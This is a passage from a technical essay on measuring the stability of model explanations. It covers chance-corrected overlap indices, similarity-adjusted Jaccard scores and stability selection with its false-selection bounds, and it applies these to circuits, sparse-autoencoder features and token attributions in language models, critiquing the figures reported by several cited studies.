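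Here $E$ can be worked out by hand. Two random lists share 1.25 words on average. The probability that a random list contains "extremely" but not "poor" is $\frac{5}{20} \times \frac{15}{19} = 0.197$. A swap occurs when one list does this and the other does the reverse, which can happen in two ways, so its probability is $2 \times 0.197^2 = 0.078$. The four pairs raise $E$ from 1.25 to 1.56, and the adjusted score is

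$$\frac{4 - 1.56}{5 - 1.56} = 0.71.$$

### Why good models can disagree about a ranking

Swaps can occur even when the analyst has used enough data. *The Attribution Impossibility* describes a simulation in which 25 models evaluated the same loan applications using correlated income features. For 43% of the rejected applicants, the main reason for rejection depended on the model, and the most common swap was between salary and bonus.

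The paper's main theorem states that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. The three words have special meanings here:

- **Faithful:** the ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model's attribution score for it is higher. The scores themselves could still misrepresent the model.
- **Stable:** the ranking is identical for every model, so there are no degrees of stability.
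- **Complete:** for any two features, the ranking puts one above the other, without ties.

The theorem assumes the *Rashomon property*: for any two features in the same correlated group, one model scores the first higher and another scores the second higher. A complete ranking must place one of the two features above the other. If the ranking is stable, it keeps that order for every model, including the one that scores the other feature higher, so it is unfaithful to that model.

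The result depends mostly on this assumption, which the paper argues holds when training treats the two features symmetrically, making each order equally likely. Correlation alone is not enough. In data on 32,581 loans, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order remained stable because age mattered about three times as much. Still, unstable pairs were common. The researchers trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets, and 68% of the datasets had at least one correlated pair with a flip rate above 10%, meaning that more than a tenth of the models reversed the majority's order.

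The theorem does not rule out a stable top-five set, because a set doesn't order its members and so isn't complete in the theorem's sense. The paper's remedy is to average the scores over many models and report symmetric features as tied, which makes their interchangeability part of the explanation.

The paper also tests tokens, using DistilBERT, a small language model. The attribution was the average attention that each token received. For adjacent tokens in ten sentences, the researchers checked whether the order of the two scores changed between models:

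| Source of variation | Models | Adjacent pairs with a flip rate above 10% | Mean Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise added to attention weights | 10 | 88% | 0.64 |
| Fine-tuning with different seeds, 1 epoch | 5 | 14.5% | 0.96 |
| Fine-tuning with different seeds, 3 epochs | 5 | 14.5% | 0.97 |

The 14.5% figure is the better guide to ordinary retraining. The added noise was about 20 times larger than the changes fine-tuning makes to the weights, and the theorem concerns models that perform well, and a noisy copy may not. But with only five models, one that differs from the others is enough to push a pair's flip rate above 10%, and a pair that flips only occasionally could easily be missed.

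The experiment shows that fine-tuned models can rank neighbouring tokens, such as "not" and "bad", in different orders. If those models are all good, no single complete ranking can be faithful to all of them. But the experiment can't show that correlation causes the disagreement, because it tested only adjacent pairs. A comparison with distant tokens whose scores are equally close would help to separate the effect of correlation from ordinary near-ties. The experiment also doesn't show that such flips are inevitable in language models. The paper calls it "suggestive evidence" and says that a formal result for attention would need different axioms.

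### Grouping features before comparing them

A simpler adjustment is to replace each feature with the name of its correlated group and then compute the Jaccard index on the groups. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *MCIR*, report this group-level score next to the ordinary one. Their method, MCIR, scores a feature by the information it adds beyond its correlated neighbours. They compared it with SHAP and two measures of association, HSIC and PCIR, by checking how far the top 30 features from a subsample matched those from the full data. With 20% of the data, the results were:

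| Method | Exact Jaccard | Group-level Jaccard |
|---|---|---|
| HSIC | 0.674 | 0.609 |
| PCIR | 0.673 | 0.617 |
| SHAP | 0.644 | 0.574 |
| MCIR | 0.585 | 0.641 |

MCIR moves from last place to first, partly because the other methods' scores fall. The group-level index is meant to forgive swaps, but it can also lower scores because it counts each group only once. If two runs share three copies of one feature and each adds a different fourth feature, the exact Jaccard index is 3/5 but the group-level index is 1/3.

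Neither column corrects for chance, and doing so could matter a lot here. An appendix describes the data as 41 simulated household-energy features in 35 groups, but the main text attributes the same figures to a dataset with 561 features. With 41 features, two random top-30 lists would have an exact Jaccard index of about 0.58 and a group-level index of roughly 0.59 to 0.63, depending on group sizes. MCIR's exact score would then be no better than chance, and its group-level score, although the highest, would be barely better. The reversal shows that the choice of index can change the ranking of methods, but it is weak evidence that MCIR is more stable.

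### Who decides what counts as similar

The similarity threshold gives the analyst another free parameter. In the film-review example, the adjusted score depends heavily on how many of the four word pairs count as interchangeable:

| Interchangeable pairs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted score | −0.33 | −0.09 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.71 |

Neither list changes, so an analyst could turn a result worse than chance into a good one just by loosening the definition of similarity. Correcting for chance doesn't prevent this, because each extra pair raises the observed overlap by 1 but $E$ by only 0.078.

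The threshold can also change which method looks more stable. Sengupta and colleagues varied it from 0.60 to 0.95 on the 561-feature dataset of motion-sensor measurements. PCIR had a higher group-level score than HSIC at 0.60 and 0.70, but a lower one from 0.75 upwards. SHAP came first at every threshold tested.

Words are harder to compare, because there is no obvious correlation to compute between two words in a single sentence. *Quantifying True Robustness* (Burger, 2025) uses synonyms to compare explanations before and after a rewording. In one example, the rewording changes a patient's "worried" to "alarmed", "sick" to "sickly" and "really" to "real". Giving partial credit for these pairs raises the Jaccard index from 0.40 to 0.64. This seems reasonable, since an exact match is impossible once the original word is gone.

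The amount of credit depends on the formula and on the source of the synonyms. In Burger's example, three word pairs with similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 score 0.3 if the two words in each pair count separately in the union, and 0.6 if they count once. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (2025) counts them separately.

Burger then rescored attacks that replaced words with synonyms in order to change an explanation. An attack succeeded if the similarity between the old and new explanations fell below a threshold. These are the average success rates under the Jaccard index:

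| Source of word similarity | Tweets | Descriptions of symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| None (exact matches only) | 54% | 64% |
| WordNet, a thesaurus | 34% | 28% |
| fastText word vectors | 2% | 7% |
| GloVe word vectors | 1% | 8% |

The choice of source clearly matters for the Jaccard index, although Burger concludes that it is not particularly important. On tweets, a third of the attacks succeed when the similarities come from the thesaurus, and almost none do when they come from word vectors. Burger notes that word vectors can assign some similarity even to "good" and "frog", so they may well overstate how similar words are. The attacks were also designed to lower the unweighted scores, so attacks designed to lower the weighted scores might succeed more often.

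### Correlated candidates with different roles

A more basic objection is that correlation doesn't make two features interchangeable. Sengupta and colleagues give an example where an output depends on a feature $X_1$ but not on $X_2$, a noisy copy of $X_1$. The two can correlate at 0.95, yet changing $X_2$ alone has no effect on the output. If one run selects $X_1$ and another selects $X_2$, SMA-Count with $\theta = 0.9$ would count the runs as agreeing, even though the second selected a feature that doesn't drive the output. Similarly, a drug that targets a gene merely associated with a disease may do nothing, however closely that gene's activity follows that of the gene responsible.

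Models can also treat strongly correlated features very differently. In another simulation in *The Attribution Impossibility*, income and credit score had a correlation of 0.98, but all 25 models agreed on which mattered more. If a later run reversed that order, something in the model would probably have changed, and an adjusted index could hide the change.

Using absolute correlations also treats features that move in opposite directions as similar. Most of the data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed cared whether a feature counted for or against a prediction, so they would not regard swapping two such features as harmless.

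In the film review, "not" and "bad" belong together, but it is doubtful that they are interchangeable. Deleting "not" turns mild praise of the plot into criticism, while deleting "bad" leaves an unfinished phrase. Treating "extremely" and "poor" as interchangeable is easier to defend, though only "poor" is negative on its own.

*Robust Selection Stability Estimation in Correlated Spaces* argues that the contributions features share in a predictive model depend on more than their correlations, and it proposes an index that takes those contributions into account. For language models, the analyst can test whether two features are interchangeable by removing each one alone and then both together. If they are, removing either one should change little while the other remains, and removing both should change much more. This test takes extra runs of the model, but it measures what the features do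 there rather than how often they occur together.

Defenders of adjusted indices can accept these objections and still report an adjusted score alongside the exact one, as Sengupta and colleagues do. A low exact score with a high adjusted score means that most of the disagreement is swaps the similarity rule allows. Both scores should come from the same family, such as Kuncheva's index and SMA-Count for sets of equal size, so that the gap between them comes only from the similarity matrix. The analyst should also fix the threshold before looking at the runs and list the swaps that received credit. For the film review, the analyst would report −0.33 and 0.71 together with the four pairs. A reader who rejects the swap of "not" for "bad" can then recalculate the adjusted score as 0.43.

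## Keeping only what is selected again and again

Adjusting for similarity still leaves one score for the whole explanation, and that score can be low even when almost every run selects the candidates that matter. Nouraie and Muller (2024), in *On the Selection Stability of Stability Selection and Its Applications*, simulated 50 observations of 500 variables, of which only two affected the outcome. They ran the lasso, a regression whose penalty sets most coefficients to exactly zero, on 500 random halves of the data. With the penalty that predicted best, Nogueira's measure was below 0.4, which is "poor" on Fleiss' scale, yet each of the two relevant variables was selected in at least 99.4% of the runs. The instability came from irrelevant variables that were selected in some runs but not others.

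Some statisticians therefore prefer to give each candidate its own selection frequency. Stability selection keeps every candidate whose frequency reaches a threshold. It combines many unstable lists into one but does not measure how stable that list is. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2009) introduced it in *Stability Selection* as a way "to enhance and improve existing methods" of selection.

### How the procedure works

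Applied to a circuit, the procedure would have five steps:

1. Draw half of the prompts at random, without repeats.
2. Run the circuit-finding method on that half and record which edges it selects.
3. Repeat both steps, usually about 100 times, to fill a selection matrix.
4. Compute the selection frequency of each edge.
5. Keep the edges whose frequency is at least $\pi$, a threshold that usually lies between 0.6 and 0.9.

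If the method has a setting, such as the lasso's penalty, the original version runs it at a range of values and scores each candidate by its highest selection frequency across them.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested the idea on 4,088 bacterial genes, looking for those linked to vitamin production. They left six promising genes unchanged and shuffled the values of all the others across the samples, which removed any link between those genes and vitamin production. An ordinary lasso, tuned for prediction, selected 14 of the shuffled genes. When they ranked the genes by selection frequency, the top four were all unshuffled. When they also changed the penalties at random, all six unshuffled genes ranked above every shuffled one.

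### The bound on false selections

The procedure's main attraction is a limit on errors. Let $V$ be the number of irrelevant candidates that pass the threshold, $\bar k$ the mean number that a run selects, and $d$ the number of candidates. Then

$$E(V) \le \frac{1}{2\pi-1}\cdot\frac{\bar k^2}{d}.$$

Papers on the subject usually write this as $q^2/((2\pi-1)p)$, with $q$ for $\bar k$ and $p$ for $d$. The fraction $\bar k^2/d$ is the number of candidates that two random lists share on average.

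The bound assumes that the irrelevant candidates are *exchangeable* and that the original method does no worse than random guessing. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (Hofner, Boccuto and Göker, 2018) explains that exchangeability means, in practice, that each irrelevant candidate has the same probability of selection. The data points must also be independent.

Under the two assumptions, a run selects any given irrelevant candidate with probability at most $\bar k/d$. Two halves with no data in common are independent, so both select it with probability at most $(\bar k/d)^2$. If the candidate passes a threshold of 0.9, at most 10% of the halves miss it, so at least one half misses it in at most 20% of the splits, and both select it in at least 80%. The expected share of splits in which both select it is at most $(\bar k/d)^2$, so by Markov's inequality that share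 reaches 0.8 with probability at most $(\bar k/d)^2/0.8$. Summing over at most $d$ irrelevant candidates gives the bound. The proof requires two separate halves, which is why Hofner and colleagues insist that the subsample size is not a setting to tune.

With $\pi = 0.9$, the bound gives very different assurances for the three kinds of explanation:

| Explanation | Selected per run | Candidates | Expected false selections, at most | Most that can pass |
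|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit in GPT-2 small | 200 | 32,491 | 1.5 | 222 |
| SAE features | 64 | 16,384 | 0.3 | 71 |
| Tokens of a short sentence | 5 | 20 | 1.6 | 5 |

The frequencies add up to $\bar k$, so at most $\bar k/0.9$ candidates can reach 0.9, which gives the last column. One or two false edges would hardly matter among 200, but they would matter if only ten edges passed. The limit on false edges grows with the square of the circuit's size. For the 325 to 650 edges that Hanna and colleagues aimed for, it is 4 to 16.

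For tokens the bound is useless, since 1.6 false selections could be a third of the explanation. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because even at $\pi = 1$ the limit is 1.25. Hofner and colleagues advise first fixing the threshold and the number of errors to tolerate, then calculating how many features to select per run. Limiting false selections to 0.5 at $\pi = 0.9$ would mean selecting only two tokens per run.

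A single sentence also has no sample to halve. LIME and SHAP create one by drawing random groups of words to delete, and an analyst could run the procedure on halves of that sample. But if the explanation changes because the sample is too small, it is simpler to draw a larger one. The SAE row likewise assumes that each run picks its 64 features from half of a set of texts, for example by their average activity. Rewording one input and recording the active features also gives frequencies, but the bound doesn't apply to them.

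### Complementary pairs

Strictly, Meinshausen and Bühlmann's bound holds only if the analyst runs the method on every possible half of the data. With 100 prompts, there are about $10^{29}$ halves. Shah and Samworth (2018), in *Variable selection with error control*, removed this requirement by splitting the data in two, running the method on both halves, and repeating with new splits. The bound then holds for any number of splits, even one.

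Using only one pair would still be a poor choice. Dezeure, Bühlmann and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Inference*, describe a related method that selects variables on one half of the data and tests them on the other. 50 random splits of the vitamin data gave such different results for the same gene that they call the method a "p-value lottery". They recommend combining 50 or 100 splits.

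The more important change is in what the bound controls. Shah and Samworth drop both assumptions, and in exchange they no longer count irrelevant candidates. They count candidates with a low probability of selection, meaning those that the method would rarely select from a fresh dataset of half the size. If "rarely" means with probability at most $\theta$, the expected number of such candidates that pass is at most

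$$\frac{\theta}{2\pi-1} \times (\text{the expected number of them that one run selects}).$$

When $\theta$ is the average selection probability, $\bar k/d$, the limit is never higher than the original one. In their example, a method selects 50 of 1,000 variables and the threshold is 0.6. The factor is $0.05/0.2$, so the procedure keeps at most a quarter as many below-average variables as a single run would select.

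They also tighten the limit by assuming that, for each of these candidates, the share of splits in which both halves select it has a single-peaked distribution. Their simulations support this assumption. With 50 pairs and a threshold of 0.9, the three limits in the table fall to about 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5. A limit of half a false token out of five is more tolerable, but still a weak guarantee.

This version suits explanations better because it doesn't require anyone to say which candidates are truly relevant. However, its bound protects against flukes but gives almost no protection against edges that the method selects half the time. For the 200-edge circuit, a below-average edge is one that the method selects less than 0.7% of the time. Extending the guarantee to edges with a selection probability of up to 10% could raise the limit to 25.

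### What would count as a false edge

In a regression, a false selection is a selected variable whose true coefficient is zero. Meinshausen and Bühlmann could check their bound on real gene measurements only because they had generated the outcomes themselves and so knew which genes affected them. The number of false selections stayed close to the intended level, even though real genes are probably not exchangeable.

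Nobody has such a list for a circuit in a trained language model. Most edges probably have some effect on the output, however small, so under the regression definition there may be hardly any false edges to limit. An analyst could instead define the true circuit as the one that the method would find with unlimited prompts. That definition is clear, but it counts an edge as "true" whenever the method would select it with unlimited prompts, even if the method is wrong.

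The exchangeability assumption also fails easily. In the earlier example, a procedure ignores the model and picks five of a sentence's eight content words at random, so every selection is false. Each content word has a selection frequency of 5/8, or 0.625, and with enough runs all eight pass a threshold of 0.6. The original bound allows at most 6.25 false selections at that threshold. It fails because the procedure never picks the other 12 tokens, so the candidates are not exchangeable. Shah and Samworth's bound still holds, but only because it doesn't count the content words, whose selection probability is above average. A threshold of 0.9 would remove all eight, which is a good reason to prefer a high threshold.

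Researchers often generate prompts from a template, such as two people going somewhere and one giving the other an object, and fill in random names, places and objects. Prompts from one template can be statistically independent, but every half of the data contains the same sentence structure. An edge that responds only to this structure will be selected every time, and the guarantee extends only to new prompts from the same template. With several templates, prompts from the same template are more alike than independent draws would be, so the analyst should halve the set of templates instead of the set of prompts.

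A consistent bias also passes the filter. If an attribution method gives the final full stop a high score whatever the model does, the full stop has a frequency of 1. The assumption that the method beats random guessing is meant to exclude such cases, but the frequencies can't show whether it holds. A control experiment can help. Meinshausen and Bühlmann applied the procedure to a network of 160 genes after shuffling each gene's values separately, which destroyed every real connection. With the limit set at 30 false connections out of 12,720 possible ones, the procedure returned very few or none. For explanations, the analyst could run a similar control on the random-weights network suggested earlier as a chance baseline and count how many candidates pass.

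### Correlated candidates split the vote

Stability selection can also discard candidates that matter. In the four-run example, where A and A′ are near-copies and so are B and B′, every gene has a selection frequency of 0.5. None passes a threshold of 0.6, although each run found both signals. Shah and Samworth describe such variables as splitting the vote.

Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, prove for a simple case that when two variables are equally good stand-ins for the same hidden cause, the lasso tends to pick one at random and leave the other out until later. With ten stand-ins, each one's selection frequency drifts towards 0.1. In a simulation with ten stand-ins, ten weaker but genuine variables and 80 irrelevant ones, many of the weaker variables were selected more often than the stand-ins, although any one stand-in would have been the best single predictor.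 For most model sizes, stability selection predicted worse than the lasso alone.

Their remedy is to count how often a run selects at least one member of a group. In the four-run example, the groups {A, A′} and {B, B′} each have a frequency of 1. Faletto and Bien show that error bounds like the original ones still hold for groups. But the analyst has to choose the groups, which raises the dispute over what counts as interchangeable again. *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) avoids groups by removing the correlations between variables before selection.

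How much similar features split the selections between them depends on the explanation method. The lasso can drop a variable because it has already chosen a similar one. Edge attribution patching scores every edge separately, so two edges with nearly the same effect get nearly the same score and usually enter the circuit together. They split the selections mainly when both scores are close to the cut-off. Splitting is more likely when the model is retrained, since one copy may rely on "extremely" and the next on "poor".

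### Uses on language models

Few published papers apply stability selection to circuits or SAE features, and the closest ones do not keep its bound on false selections.

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) explicitly adapts the procedure but varies the settings instead of the data. The method builds one graph of influences between features for a single prompt, prunes it with several combinations of thresholds, and records how often each edge survives. Edges that survive every time form the "core", those that survive at least half the time are "contingent", and the rest are "noise". The combinations must not be nested, because if each is stricter than the last, the core is the result of the strictest. On 20 prompts, replacing the activity of the core's nodes with activity from a prompt with a different answer moved the output towards that answer by 19.4 on average, compared with 6.8 for randomly chosen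 nodes.

Parekh states that the error guarantee no longer holds because the settings are a fixed list, not a random sample. The frequencies also have a different meaning, largely reflecting how strong an edge is. In one experiment, edges kept in all 25 combinations had about 70 times the average influence of those kept in only one. The frequency therefore can't show whether an edge would reappear with other prompts, and calling a weak edge "noise" is misleading.

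In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) vary the data using a method from research on protecting classifiers against small changes in the input. They delete prompts at random, find a circuit from the remainder, and repeat this 1,000 times. They keep an edge only if they can be confident that its selection probability is above a threshold, so they leave out uncertain edges. When studying how GPT-2 small completes a span of years, they deleted each of 100 prompts with probability 0.99, leaving one prompt per run on average. In the best of the nine combinations of settings they tried, the resulting circuit matched the ordinary circuit's perfect accuracy with 75% fewer edges.

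In this case, Anani and colleagues say their guarantee means the circuit would stay the same if up to 50 prompts were added, removed or replaced. Their proof shows only that a retained edge would still appear in more than half of the runs on the altered dataset, but an edge must appear in more than 90% of runs to stay in the circuit. The guarantee also doesn't limit false selections, since edges selected because of a consistent bias would satisfy it too.

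A less strict version of this method filters edges by the sign of their scores. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad et al., 2025) computed scores on ten bootstrap samples and kept only edges whose confidence interval lay clearly on one side of zero. In all six combinations of model and task, the filter helped to find edges that support the model's performance. In four of the six, however, it made the circuits match the model's overall behaviour less closely, so removing unstable edges can reduce faithfulness. The interval is also too narrow, because the paper divides the spread of the bootstrap scores by the square root of the number of bootstrap samples, even though that spread already estimates the uncertainty. As a result, almost any edge would pass the filter with enough bootstrap samples.

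For SAE features, *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses a rival technique called knockoffs, which creates an artificial copy of each feature and keeps the features that clearly beat their copies. Each copy has the same correlations with the other features as the original but no link of its own to the outcome. The method controls the expected share of false selections, not their number. It needs a labelled task, and it counts a feature as "real" if the feature carries information about the labels, whether or not the model uses that information. Studies such as *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* instead test whether a feature reappears when the SAE is retrained. According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a feature that doesn't reappear may reflect an arbitrary choice of directions rather than noise.

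### When nothing passes

On difficult data, a high threshold may leave no explanation. Nouraie and Muller applied stability selection to the vitamin data, using 71 samples, and to 3,083 gene probes from 120 rats. The highest frequencies were 0.61 and 0.64 respectively, so a threshold of 0.9 would have kept nothing. In *Loss-guided Stability Selection*, Werner (2022) warns that on noisy data, irrelevant variables can be selected more often than relevant ones. Werner proposes choosing the threshold that gives the best predictions on held-out data, although the number of errors is then no longer fixed in advance. For a circuit, the equivalent would be the threshold at which the circuit best reproduces the model's behaviour on new prompts.

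Nouraie and Muller recommend computing Nogueira's measure on the procedure's selection matrix. The measure was just over 0.2 for the vitamin data and about 0.15 for the rat data, and it took around 200 subsamples to settle, twice the usual number. They also use it to choose the lasso's penalty, taking the smallest one that brings the measure to 0.75. If none does, they take the smallest one that brings it within one standard deviation of its highest value.

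The measure is a useful warning, but it describes the individual runs, not the list the procedure returns. In their simulation the runs scored poorly, yet a threshold of 0.9 would have kept both relevant variables. To measure the stability of the final list, the analyst has to repeat the entire procedure on several resampled datasets and compare the lists, as Nogueira and colleagues did. Twenty repeats of 100 subsamples would require 2,000 circuit searches. Anani and colleagues made this practical by computing the scores for each example once, storing them, and recombining them for every subsample. In their image experiments, 1,000 runs took only 2.4 times as long as one.

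## Token attributions: few candidates and much chance overlap

The rival views first disagree on whether to correct for chance. The correction is most likely to matter for explanations over input words, because a short text has few words to choose from. By the shortcut formula given earlier, two random top-five lists have a Jaccard index of about 0.14 for a 20-word text and 0.01 for a 250-word text. Raw scores from short and long texts are therefore not comparable.

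Selecting a fixed share of the words avoids part of the problem. Zafar and colleagues take the top quarter, which gives a chance level of about 0.14 for texts of any length. But a quarter of a 215-word review is 54 words, more than anyone would read as an explanation. A fixed share also equalises only the average chance overlap. *More Than Words* (2021) compared trained with untrained models and found no overlap in 49% of cases for the top quarter of sentences, compared with 8% for the top quarter of tokens. Some of this gap may be due to chance, because the top quarter of a short text may be a single sentence, which random selection usually misses.

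### Six models on texts of three lengths

Zhang and colleagues compared two encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, which are fairly small models that read a whole text at once, with four decoders, which generate text: Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion. For each model, they took 200 texts from each of three datasets: SST-2 (sentences from film reviews), AG News (short news items) and IMDB (full film reviews). They altered every text in six ways, each at three levels of severity, for a total of 64,800 cases. They used leave-one-out to score each word before and after the change.

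Their main measure is the *flip rate*, the share of cases in which the top word changed. It averaged 0.470 for the encoders and 0.125 for the decoders. Deleting words caused the most flips in the encoders (0.834, against 0.692 for shuffling), and shuffling words caused the most in the decoders (0.221, against 0.198 for deletion). Synonyms and back-translation caused hardly any in either family. Their second measure was the Jaccard index between the top-five sets.

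Zhang and colleagues describe the texts only as short, medium-length and full-length, but other researchers have measured these datasets. *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2023) gives averages of 20, 43 and 215 words. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *SEAT*, give 19 for the film-review sentences, and *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) gives 38 for AG News and 234 for IMDB. The last two columns below are estimates of what a corrected index would have shown, not results that Zhang and colleagues published. The estimates convert each mean Jaccard index into feature agreement and then into Kuncheva's index, using lengths of 20, 43 and 215.

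| Dataset | Jaccard of random lists | BERT, Jaccard | Llama 70B, Jaccard | BERT, corrected (estimate) | Llama 70B, corrected (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.14 | 0.713 | 0.902 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| AG News | 0.06 | 0.648 | 0.873 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.01 | 0.487 | 0.906 | 0.65 | 0.95 |

Chance overlap explains a little over a quarter of BERT's fall in feature agreement between SST-2 and IMDB, which is 0.18 before correcting for chance and 0.13 after. It explains more than half of the much smaller fall between SST-2 and AG News. Subtracting the chance level from each Jaccard index would attribute more than half of the fall between SST-2 and IMDB to chance. That overstates the effect, because the correction should shrink as agreement rises, and identical lists score 1 at any length.

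Llama 70B is well ahead of BERT on every dataset, with or without the correction, but the correction makes the gap depend less on text length. In feature agreement, Llama's lead is 0.12 on SST-2 and 0.30 on IMDB, about two and a half times as large. After correction, the leads are 0.15 and 0.30, so the IMDB lead is only twice as large. Zhang and colleagues' observation that the gap is widest on long texts still holds, though the effect is weaker than in the raw scores.

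The flip rate is a partial check because chance agreement barely affects it. A top word chosen at random matches one time in 20 on SST-2 and one time in 215 on IMDB. Correcting for this reduces the rise in BERT's flip rate only from 0.18 to 0.16. Most of BERT's instability on long texts must therefore come from something other than chance agreement.

### How far to trust the estimates

The estimates depend on the lengths used. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) gives an average of 9.41 words for SST-2, but that figure is for the training data, which include many sentence fragments, whereas Zhang and colleagues used test examples. Using 9.41 words would reverse the conclusion, because BERT's corrected score on SST-2 would be 0.64 and the difference from IMDB would disappear.

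Even the correct average sentence length is too crude for estimating chance overlap. The chance level is much higher in an eight-word sentence than in a 20-word one, and in a five-word sentence the top five words are the whole sentence. Short sentences therefore need a larger correction than one based on the average length, so the estimates for SST-2 are probably somewhat too high.

Converting an average Jaccard index also gives only an upper limit on mean feature agreement. If every pair of lists were either identical or disjoint, mean feature agreement would equal the mean Jaccard index, and BERT's corrected scores would be 0.62 on SST-2 and 0.47 on IMDB. The possible ranges overlap slightly (0.62 to 0.78 for SST-2 and 0.47 to 0.65 for IMDB), so the fall from SST-2 to IMDB could vanish. That would take an unusual pattern of results, but ruling it out would require scores for individual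 texts.

Text length also affects the experiment in a way that no chance correction can fix. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, a word-level change at 5% severity alters 5% of the words, rounded down, which is ten words in a 215-word review but none in a sentence of fewer than 20 words. The short sentence stays the same, and because the models answer deterministically, the overlap is 1. This applies to three of the 18 combinations of change and severity. If half of the SST-2 sentences are that short, excluding these cases lowers BERT's average from 0.71 to 0.69.

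The gap between encoders and decoders raises more serious doubts. RoBERTa changed its label in at most one of 3,600 cases on each dataset, even though some of the edits deleted a fifth of the words. A very robust classifier might do this, but so would one that gives every text the same label. The paper describes no fine-tuning of the encoders, and without it their final layers would be essentially random. The encoder scores would then be weak evidence about the classifiers that companies use.

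The decoders may have the opposite problem. A large model can give its answer such a high probability that deleting any one word hardly changes it, so many words score near zero. When words tie exactly, Zhang and colleagues choose the leftmost, so a text full of ties would get nearly the same top words before and after a change. To check whether very confident predictions could explain the stability, they keep only the cases where the label stayed the same, and the gap persists (0.471 for BERT and 0.075 for Llama 70B). But this check doesn't remove ties. Reporting how many of the top five words had scores clearly above zero would help show whether ties contribute to the stability.

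They also tried LIME on 180 cases with BERT and SST-2. LIME had a flip rate of 0.744 and a top-five overlap of 0.513, compared with 0.589 and 0.549 for leave-one-out. This suggests that BERT's instability isn't due to leave-one-out alone. The comparison can't rule out the model's set-up as a cause, because it was the same for both methods.

### When there are hardly more candidates than places

Chance overlap is a bigger problem when the candidates are parts of a prompt. In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) split prompts into units such as an instruction, a retrieved passage and a question. (This paper is separate from the MCIR paper discussed earlier.) They ran GPT-2 on a question-answering dataset, duplicated, paraphrased or reordered the units, and kept only the cases where the output stayed the same.

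They compared their own method, RISE, with attention and leave-one-out, both applied to whole units. RISE scores a unit by how much information it adds about the output once the rest of the prompt is known. Besides rank correlation and top-five overlap, they measured *duplicate splitting*, the extent to which a method spreads credit over copies of the same unit (lower is better).

| Method | Spearman correlation | Top-five overlap | Duplicate splitting |
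|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| RISE | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The overlap column is almost impossible to interpret without the number of units. The example prompt has five, and any two top-five lists from five units contain the same units. With six units, random top-five lists have an average feature agreement of 0.83, which equals the score for leave-one-out and exceeds the score for RISE. With seven, the average is 0.71. The high scores in the column may therefore be no evidence of stability. A top-two overlap would have been more informative.

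Duplicate splitting is worth measuring because a stable method can still mislead by treating five copies of an instruction as five separate influences. But the results are hard to use. Sengupta and colleagues credit RISE with the strongest suppression of duplicates, yet attention scores better in this table. An appendix gives RISE much better figures for the same three kinds of change, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.74, overlaps of 0.86 to 0.91 and duplicate splitting of 0.06 to 0.10. Averaging these figures cannot produce the values in the table, so either the set-ups differed or one set of figures is wrong. In a further test on 30 cases with overlapping passages, RISE and leave-one-out had identical scores to the last decimal.

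The theory has a related problem with duplicates. If a prompt contains two exact copies of an instruction, both get a RISE score of zero, because each adds nothing once the other is known. Sengupta and colleagues prove this, but they also state that adding a redundant unit leaves the scores of the original units unchanged, which can't be true if the redundant unit is a copy of an important one. In practice, duplicating the most important instruction could move it to the bottom of the ranking, and an explanation could then omit it just because it appears twice. This effect may partly explain the correlation of 0.31.

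Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, estimate the importance of single words in a prompt. Their method, gSMILE, resembles LIME, but because the models write free text, it measures how much the meaning of the output changes when words in the prompt change. To test stability, they added one token to the end of each of ten prompts and compared the sets of important words before and after. The mean Jaccard index was 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.45 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.44 for Claude 2.1.

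Ten prompts are too few to rank these models. Changing one prompt from no overlap to full overlap would raise a model's mean by 0.1. If the index has a standard deviation of 0.25 across prompts, which is plausible for such short texts, the difference of 0.17 between GPT-3.5 and Llama has a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.39. Using the same prompts for all three models could narrow the interval, but checking this would require the scores for each prompt.

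It is unclear whether 0.44 is better than chance, because that depends on how many words count as important. The example prompt, "What is the meaning of life?", has six words. Two random two-word sets drawn from it have a mean Jaccard index of 0.24. The mean is 0.37 for three-word sets and 0.52 for four-word sets.

Some of the disagreement may also come from variation between runs rather than from the added token. When Dehghani and colleagues explained that one prompt ten times without changing it, the standard deviation of the word scores was 0.005 for GPT-3.5, 0.033 for Claude and 0.066 for Llama. GPT-3.5 might therefore have scored highest on stability just because its explanations vary least between identical runs. Comparing two runs on the unchanged prompt would have given the right baseline.

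### Overlap that comes from position

Correcting for text length still assumes that every word is equally likely to be chosen. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), a study of which sentences models and people pick out as important, shows how wrong this assumption can be. Each list contained 20% of a document's sentences, so uniform random lists would overlap by 20%. Two models' lists overlapped by 62.3%. When the researchers replaced each chosen sentence with a random one of similar position and length, the expected overlap was 42.0%, more than twice the uniform level.

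In earlier versions of their baseline, the random sets were smaller than the real ones, which made chance overlap look too low and the models' agreement too high. They checked the final version by including a selector that picks sentences at random, and its excess agreement with every other selector was within 0.006 of zero.

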